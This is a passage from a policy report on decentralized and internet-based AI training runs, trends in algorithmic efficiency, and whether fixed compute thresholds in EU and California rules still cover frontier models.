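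However, the number of partners grew with the number of replicas. With 128 replicas, each one sent 3 percent of the model to each of 64 others at every step. That adds up to two full copies of the model, as much as ordinary training sends. When Cagnasso and colleagues limited each replica to four partners, the loss with 128 replicas rose to 3.52, an increase equivalent to about a fivefold difference in compute. SPICE therefore shows that many replicas can train well together if they communicate enough, but not that they can do so over slow links.

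SPICE reduces traffic when there are few replicas. On eight GPUs with links capped at 1 gigabit per second, it trained a 551-million-parameter model in 26 hours, while ordinary training took almost 70. It still sent about twice as much data per step as uncompressed DiLoCo synchronizing every 30 steps, because SPICE communicates after every step.

For a developer trying to get around chip rules, the number of replicas matters more than the number of chips. A replica can be a whole data center with fast internal links, so ten sites need only ten replicas. On Epoch AI's curve, ten replicas need about 1.6 times as much compute to train an equally good model. The developer in the earlier example, who divided 2,600 H100s among ten data centers, would need about 160 days instead of 100. The extra operations count toward the developer's training compute, which would rise from 9 × 10^24 to about 1.4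 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the European threshold.

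## How large have internet-trained models become?

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, is the largest model that separate chip owners are known to have trained together over the internet. Its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which 140 H100s in one building could perform in 100 days. This compute is about 5% of the EU threshold and about 0.1% of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. The main obstacle to larger runs is now the small number of people who own suitable chips and have a reason to contribute them, rather than slow connections.

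### The completed runs

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved participants with 8 H100s each |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 at a time, at least 70 in all, with 8 B200s each |
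| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 machines in all, up to 60 at a time, mostly with consumer GPUs |

The companies Prime Intellect and Nous Research chose who could take part in INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were open to strangers.

Covenant-72B used a relative of DiLoCo, so every participant had to hold the whole model, which takes about 1.15 terabytes in training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) say in *Covenant-72B* that the project expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, which together have about 1.5 terabytes of memory. The run was the largest over the internet but used only about 135 chips at a time, and few individuals could afford the eight expected of each participant. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging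 updates, with upload speeds of no more than 110 Mbps.

Pluralis-8B is the best test of consumer hardware. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, split the model into seven pipeline stages so a participant needed only one card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Of the contributed machines, 55 percent had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090), and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-center card.

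The run used little compute for its number of machines. At its height, the network had a combined peak speed of about 4 × 10^16 operations per second, equal to that of 40 H100s. For the same peak speed, it processed 63 percent as much text as a conventional H100 cluster. About 22 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could have done the training in the same 40 days. Covenant-72B used 15 times as much compute as this run.

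Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. It alone ran the first and last stages, which had 30 percent of the computing power, and it ran four machines in each of the five middle stages. Many of the contributed machines were probably not home computers, since the median one had 504 gigabytes of RAM.

### How good are the models?

Lidin and colleagues ran seven standard tests on three internet-trained models and three conventionally trained ones. The table gives each model's average score and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

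| Model | Training | FLOP | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 57.7 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Conventional | 8.4 × 10^22 | 61.3 | 41.7 |
| Consilience | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 49.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 | Conventional | 5.5 × 10^23 | 69.3 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Conventional | 8.4 × 10^23 | 71.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B matched K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, with slightly less compute. INTELLECT-1 was somewhat worse than LLaMA-2-7B, which used 40 percent more compute. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a small Qwen model that Alibaba released around the same time and trained with similar compute. Consilience did much worse than LLaMA-2-7B with more than three times the compute, although the tested version came from the first run of an ongoing project.

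These comparisons probably favor Covenant-72B, because training data and methods have improved since Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023. A fair test would be to train a second 72-billion-parameter model on the same data in one data center, which nobody has done. After a short round of fine-tuning, Covenant-72B scored higher than K2's chat version on competition mathematics (26.3 against 19.1) but much lower on grade-school word problems (63.9 against 79.0). Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compares Covenant-72B to a model that users would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

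Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B with a conventional run on the same data, using training loss instead of benchmarks. The conventional run stopped at 27,000 of the 60,000 steps with a slightly lower loss. But it used the same compressed design and infrequent averaging as Pluralis-8B, so the small difference measures the harm from unreliable machines and connections, not any harm from the compression itself.

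### Have larger runs followed?

Several projects have announced larger models, but as of early December 2026 none is known to have finished a run with more compute than Covenant-72B.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the project trained the model on 48 A100 chips in five American data centers and stopped after two days because of the cost. The model had processed only 1.1 billion tokens by then, so the run took about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/700 of Covenant's total. The run showed that a pipeline of 16 separate machines can train a model of that size at a reasonable speed, but it did not produce a useful model.

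The company 0G advertises a system for training models with 107 billion parameters. Its own comparison, *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training*, describes the system as a general framework and Covenant-72B as a finished model that anyone can download.

The most ambitious promise came from Bittensor, the cryptocurrency network that hosted Covenant's run. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reports that in spring 2026 Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves (known as Const) said a new project, Teutonic, would train a model with a trillion parameters. By August the project had produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Its planned successor has 110 billion, but the starting version described in greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* had random weights and had not begun pre-training.

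Teutonic is also a different kind of project, a competition in which participants take the current best model, train it further on their own, and submit the result as a challenge. If the submitted model predicts test text significantly better than the current one, it becomes the new starting point. The first competition lasted 70 days, and 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The method needs no fast links between participants, but it wastes the losers' work and doesn't combine many machines into a larger one.

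The winning model averaged 62.3 percent on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6 for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters. However, dendriteholdings does not identify the training data or say whether anyone checked it for test questions. The project also let participants use any hardware, so the result is weak evidence of how much compute the internet can supply.

### Are internet runs catching up?

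In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the compute used in decentralized training had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier models used about 1,000 times as much compute, but that amount was growing only about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thought this unlikely before 2030 because it would be hard to gather enough chips in the networks.

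Growth has since slowed. The record rose eightfold in the 16 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year, and no known run has broken it in the nine months since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still puts growth at the frontier at fivefold a year. Internet training has therefore not been closing the gap with the frontier since late 2024, though so few projects are involved that one well-funded run could change that.

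### How much compute could a network gather?

Epoch AI used three yardsticks to estimate how large decentralized networks could become.

The most generous upper limit is the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. The largest data center had the equivalent of about 300,000. Reaching the American threshold in 100 days takes 29,000 H100s, less than 0.2 percent of the world's stock, so a network could do a lot of training with a small share of chips that would otherwise sit idle.

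Few chips are likely to be idle, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute use less than half of the world's total. But much of the rest runs recommendation systems, image generators and the models of smaller companies. GPU rental prices also rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, so owners can easily rent out spare chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a network growing 20-fold a year would have to take a rapidly rising share of them.

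The second yardstick is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A network running at that rate for 100 days could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold.

The hardware for this exists. At the efficiency Pluralis achieved, about 25,000 machines like those in its run would be enough. That is about 250 times as many as it had working at once, and nobody has shown that so many can train one model well. Folding@home avoids this problem because its volunteers work on separate simulations and don't have to exchange updates. It also peaked in 2020, when people joined to help coronavirus research, and few volunteers are likely to feel as strongly about training a language model. Pluralis did have more applicants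 than places, but the requests to join came from only 612 separate internet addresses.

The third comparison is Bitcoin, which shows what people will build when a network pays them. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, based on a cost of $30 million for each 10^18 guesses per second. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data center, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

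This comparison is about money, since Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train neural networks. It also assumes a training network could attract as much investment as the most valuable cryptocurrency. But Covenant's network, at its limit of 20 participants, had 160 chips, worth about $7 million at the prices Epoch AI uses for similar hardware. Miners can earn bitcoins even if nobody has a use for their calculations, whereas investors in a training network need the model to be worth something or the network's currency to hold its value.

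Epoch AI concludes from the Folding@home and Bitcoin figures that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It says the current growth rate could therefore last three to six years. But by its own figures, the networks would reach these limits sooner, because compute growing 20-fold a year increases 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. If Folding@home is the better guide, the networks could train models with at most about a 25th of the compute used for Grok 4.

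Epoch AI also seems to have overstated the speed of Covenant's network. It gives 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about a 300th of a frontier data center's speed. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 7 × 10^16, which would make the data center more than 4,000 times faster. Only the lower speed is consistent with the network needing to grow 30-fold to match Folding@home.

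### Who pays for the chips?

Renting eight B200s cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026, according to Cruz. At that price, the computing used to train Covenant-72B would have cost about $1.6 million. An average of 24 participants were active at a time, but the system used updates from only 17, so the full cost was probably closer to $2.4 million. Even at the cost per operation implied by the lower figure, a run at the EU threshold would cost about $35 million, several times Jack Clark's rough estimate of $7–10 million.

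Bittensor paid Covenant's participants in its own cryptocurrency, which gave them a reason to cheat, for example by copying someone else's update. According to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, validators, who have put down a deposit, monitor the quality of the contributions and assign the rewards. The software measures how much each update reduces the model's loss on a small sample of text. It also checks that the update helps more with the text assigned to that participant than with random text, which a copied update would not do.

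A network that pays this way depends on investors' confidence in its currency. In April 2026, a month after the model's release, Covenant AI, the team behind Bittensor's largest training run, left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that nobody controlled the network "a lie", and that the currency fell 15 percent.

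Pluralis hopes to pay contributors from the model's earnings instead. No participant holds all the parameters, so nobody can run the model without the others, and the contributors could therefore charge for its use. The company has shown that it can train a model this way, but not that customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the chips.

For the same peak speed, Orion's hardware costs about 40 percent more to rent than a Covenant participant's. Cruz argues that internet training can already compete on cost, because Orion's 16 older A100 chips rent for $20 an hour and the Covenant participant's eight B200s rent for $50. But the B200s have about 3.6 times the total peak speed. Orion's advantage is that someone can join with a single chip for $1.25 an hour.

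Groups that want an open model may do better to ask for time in a data center. Marin, an open research project, began training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026 on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Marin planned to train on 18 trillion tokens, using 23 billion parameters for each token. That would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Prime Intellect, a pioneer of internet training, also chose a conventional cluster for its later model INTELLECT-3. Institutions could also share the work through a platform such as AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), which is meant for organizations that want to develop frontier models together while keeping local control.

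A company that owns large data centers has no reason to train over the public internet, since it would get slower links and a worse model for the same compute. A developer trying to evade chip rules might accept these drawbacks. Unlike a volunteer network, it would not have to persuade thousands of strangers to help if it rented or bought all the machines itself.

### Linking large data centers

Large companies train models across several sites, but they connect the sites with private optical fiber. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data center buildings. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart and achieved over 96 percent of the speed of a single site with the same number of chips.

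Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical version, with 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together they would use 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days they could perform 5 × 10^28 training operations, 100 times as many as Grok 4 took and 100,000 times as many as Covenant-72B.

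The data centers would exchange full updates after every training step, so the model would not lose quality as it does with DiLoCo. Each step would take about 4.8 seconds. To slow training by no more than 5 percent, each exchange would have to finish within a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 kilometers of fiber, which leaves most of that time for sending data. The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters, and sending its updates fast enough would require links of 6 million gigabits per second, about 55 million times the upload speed that Covenant's participants needed.

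Such links are cheap for a company on this scale. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the fiber and $120 million for the switches, which together would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

Companies still prefer a single campus when they can get enough electricity. A network of sites has more parts that can fail and needs permits from many authorities, and a future training method might require faster communication than the fiber between sites allows. Companies spread out mainly to get power, since American grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link several once they need more than 10 gigawatts.

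## How fast do better algorithms cut the compute a model needs?

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations each year, whatever chips it uses and wherever they are. Published estimates of the yearly saving range from less than twofold to almost sixtyfold, largely because researchers measure different things. The leading developers' methods seem to improve by a factor of roughly three to nine a year. The compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached falls faster, probably by a factor of ten to twenty a year. This second rate matters more to a regulator who wants to keep a dangerous capability out of reach.

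### How to measure the saving

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. It excludes gains from faster chips but usually includes gains from better training data, because these are hard to separate from gains from better methods.

The simplest test is to train old and new designs to the same score and compare how many operations each needs. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 for programs that classify photographs. They found that matching AlexNet, the best such program of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019 (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

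Retraining every important language model would cost far too much, so later studies rely on statistics. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related the score, S, to training compute, F:

S = k × ln F + b

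Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find k by comparing models that one developer trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 to the score.
2. Subtract k × ln F from each model's score. What remains is b.
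3. Measure how fast b rises among the most capable models. It rose by 0.297 a year.

A developer who wanted the same gain from compute alone would have to multiply its compute by

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The compute needed to reach a fixed score falls about sixfold a year. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.9 × 10^23 after two.

The result depends heavily on k, which the researchers could estimate from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly saving, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold saving. Including statistical error widens the range of yearly savings to between 1-fold and 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

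### Why newer estimates are higher

The 2024 study used loss instead of benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They fitted a formula in which a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the model's parameters and its data by fixed amounts. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a factor of 2.7 a year (interval 1.8 to 5.3), which other researchers usually round to 3. Growth in compute improved language models more over those years than better algorithms did.

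Loss reflects only pre-training, whereas benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which has improved a great deal since 2023. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* uses Anthropic's own data to show that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A study based on loss would have found almost no progress between them.

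Reasoning models account for much of the recent gain. By one estimate, teaching a model to reason at length before it answers improves it as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best capability scores have grown 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. However, a reasoning model needs more computation for every answer, so part of the apparent saving is computation moved from training to use.

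Company insiders have given figures in the same range. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that such figures count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilization drops from 60 to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then bring utilization back to 60 percent, the company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see only a larger cluster running at the usual efficiency. Totals measured in FLOP avoid this problem because utilization affects how long a run takes but not how many operations it needs.

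Byrnes also thinks that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning method have made training less than ten times more compute-efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30 percent a year. He attributes much of the remaining progress to data, including text written by paid experts or generated by stronger models. A developer trying to avoid the rules might not be able to afford the experts, but it can often use a stronger model's outputs.

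### Catching up with a level already reached

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also helped write the treaty proposal with the 10^24 FLOP limit. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released from 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of post-training. Scher measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each capability level, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the lowest compute fell.

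The median of the twelve slopes was a factor of 16 a year. Scher also averaged them, giving more weight to the levels he judged most informative, and got 57, which he rounded to 60.

| Study | Years covered | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Accuracy on photographs | 1.7× | 51 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Language-model loss | 2.7× | 28 months |
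| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Up to 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Level on a benchmark index | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Level on a benchmark index | 57× | 7 months |

One critic objected that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, so later models could match them with far less. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim.

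The critic's broader complaint, that the method is unreliable, is harder to answer. The slopes for individual levels ranged from a factor of 2 to 30,000 a year. The steepest came from only seven months of data, and over so short a period a few releases can produce almost any slope. The median is much less sensitive to such extremes than the average. Newer models may also score well because their developers tuned them for the tests or because test questions leaked into their training data.

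Scher and the critic disagreed more about the method than about the likely outcome. Taking other evidence into account, Scher estimated that the compute needed would fall by a factor of 20 over the coming year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. The critic expected a thirteenfold fall. DeepSeek had reached a score of 65 in September 2025 with a model that took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the critic expected the least compute needed for that score to be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a year later.

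Catching up should be faster than progress at the frontier, for three reasons. A later developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the small model's total. The later developer also knows that the goal is achievable, and often roughly how. Finally, the first model to reach a level may have been wasteful, as Grok 3 perhaps was. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which is one reason their figure is lower.

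A regulator can use the rate of catching up to estimate how long a compute limit will keep a known capability from developers below it. If a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 16 a year, the capability would come within the proposed treaty's limit in 20 months. At the older rate of 2.7, this would take more than four and a half years. The frontier rate is more useful for judging how far the leading developers could advance if their compute stopped growing.

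### Why larger developers gain more

All these estimates give one rate for developers of every size. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, attributes most of the gain from 2012 to 2023 to two changes that help larger training runs more.

The larger one was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The other corrected the balance between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favored large models trained on relatively little text. The "Chinchilla" study showed in 2022 that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion.

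Gundlach and colleagues first removed modern improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. The separate reductions multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raises the total to about 76. The trend in the 2024 study implies a factor of 22,000 over the same period.

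Accounting for scale closes most of that gap. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, gives a factor of 352. Multiplying that by 3.7 for the better balance of data and 2.6 for the changes that help equally at every scale gives a total of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP the total might be only 20, or 1.3-fold a year.

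The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 relies on a very long extrapolation. The study also stops at 2023, and its estimate of the saving from mixture of experts is only twofold, while Ant Group later measured a sevenfold saving. The study is therefore better evidence that gains depend on scale than that current progress is slow.

A rough check at small scale also suggests slower progress. A program called nanochat can train a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), faster software (2.5), better learning methods (5) and better data (8). Only the last two reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40 in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year.

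Scale has less effect on comparisons over a short period. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that would have needed 10^26 with the previous year's methods, a 3.3-fold saving. If it tested the new methods at the previous year's budget of 10^25 FLOP instead, the saving would be 2.5-fold. The difference is modest because a company's budget changes far less in one year than the industry's did in eleven. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress roughly this way.

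The developers most relevant to chip rules are large by the standards of these experiments. Covenant-72B, the largest internet-trained model, took almost 40 times as much compute as the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their largest savings. Such a developer already benefits from the transformer and from the right balance of model size and training data. If new methods also work best at large scale, a developer with 10^26 FLOP will gain more from them than one with 10^24. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether progress differs between such scales.

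### What Anthropic's figures change

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations each. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic's totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

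Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, lowered one of them in reply to that post. He had guessed that pre-training an early Claude Opus 4 model took 3 × 10^26 operations, but now worked with a quarter of that figure.

Errors of this size affect estimates of algorithmic progress only if they change over time. If outsiders had always overestimated compute by a factor of four, every model's b in the formula above would be too low by the same amount, and the yearly rise would stay at 0.297. But if their estimates were correct in 2024 and four times too high by 2026, the true compute grew more slowly than they thought, so better algorithms must have produced more of the gain. An error that grows fourfold over two years doubles each year, so a measured sixfold yearly saving would become twelvefold after correction.

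The disclosure therefore suggests that compute estimates for frontier models may be too low, but it doesn't show by how much, because Kaplan gives an upper limit instead of a figure for each model. The sixfold estimate is partly protected from this error because Meta published the compute for the Llama models used to find k. Scher used only models with relatively reliable compute estimates, which excluded many leading closed models. Estimates of how fast frontier compute is growing, such as Epoch AI's fivefold a year, are more vulnerable to such errors.

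Other companies may also differ from Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, another of its co-founders, said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

OpenAI's data suggest that pre-training loss began falling faster in 2026, though perhaps not because research sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. More compute also lowers loss, so this is not a direct measure of algorithmic progress.

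A plausible explanation is that OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had struggled for those two years to scale up pre-training. Solving that problem also let it use much more compute. If so, this was a single jump, and extending the 2026 slope into the future would greatly exaggerate progress. Capability scores have not sped up by nearly as much.

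### Would limits on compute slow the research?

Researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms, so limits on chips or training runs might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines those limits. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines this using 36 pre-training improvements that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the operations in the original paper's experiments and records the speed of the hardware.

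About half of the improvements would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed to use more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and about half if nobody had been allowed to use more than eight H100s. Even the transformer took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second could perform in 28 hours.

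Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a full model. But some of the nine needed many chips at once. The hardware used to develop ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, had the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for it. His data probably understate how much compute the research takes, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and anything companies kept secret. His count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so half of the improvements might have produced much more or much less than half of the gain. Finding the Chinchilla correction, for instance, required many large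 training runs.

Small experiments can also mislead researchers. If an idea helps only at large scale, a researcher with eight chips might test it, see no benefit and drop it. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. But researchers who are short of compute would also plan their experiments more carefully and look for methods that work well at small scale, which are the most useful methods for a developer trying to stay below a limit.

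*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that spending on compute drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. The paper derives that growth in AI's "time horizon" must be proportional to growth in compute. The time horizon is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. The historical record can't confirm the proportional relationship, because compute grew and algorithms improved steadily over the same years.

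Strict compute limits would probably have more effect in the future than they would have had in the past. Barnett found that, among algorithmic improvements that took significant compute to develop, the amount needed grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to develop. A company could stay under a 10^24 FLOP limit on single training runs by splitting the work into many smaller experiments, but a limit on its total supply of chips would force it to run fewer of them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though Anthropic's training runs were smaller than outsiders thought.

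AI systems are now doing more of this research. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish expects this could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. A company short of chips would benefit less, because it would also need chips to run the AI systems doing the research.

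## Do compute thresholds still catch the models they were written for?

California's threshold of 10^26 operations already misses some frontier models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers the larger of these models, but at recent rates of progress, a developer could match them with less compute than the EU's threshold in one to two years. Anthropic probably remains subject to California's law, because the law covers a company that has trained even one model above the threshold. The law is much weaker against a newcomer that matches the capabilities of Anthropic's models without ever training a model that large.

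### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. If a model needs C₀ operations now, an equally capable one will need C₀ ÷ g^t after t years. It drops below a threshold T after

t = ln(C₀ ÷ T) ÷ ln g

years. The table starts from a model that needs 10^26 operations and uses two rates, 3 and 6, close to the estimates in the two studies by Ho and colleagues.

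| Years later | Compute needed if g = 3 | Compute needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| **Drops below 10^25** | after 25 months | after 15 months |
| **Drops below 10^24** | after 50 months | after 31 months |

Starting from a larger model doesn't keep equally capable successors above the thresholds for long. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the slower rate, a model that matches it would fall below California's threshold after 18 months and the EU's after 43. At the faster rate, this would take 11 and 26 months. These times may be too long, since the compute needed to copy an existing capability has recently fallen faster than either rate.

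However, a constant g is a simplification. If newer improvements save less compute in small training runs than in large ones, as the transformer did, the fall shown in the lower rows of the table is too large.

Fixed thresholds can also become too broad. Chips get cheaper and companies spend more on training, so more developers cross a given threshold each year. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains the law's annual review as a response to the risk that it would gradually cover too many companies. A threshold can have both problems at once, covering a wasteful developer's mediocre model while missing an efficient developer's better one.

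### What the Claude figures mean in California

Kaplan's statement covers "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, and the exceptions may well be the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and probably Opus 5.5 could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting the statement. He thinks several earlier Opus models used less.

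California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anthropic's totals also include post-training, so the two are roughly comparable, but they could differ for models built on earlier ones. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI make some new models by continuing to pre-train old ones. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then continues training it to make two successors, one after the other, adding 3 × 10^25 each time. Each step is below the threshold, but California would count 1.2 × 10^26 operations for the second successor, which is above it.

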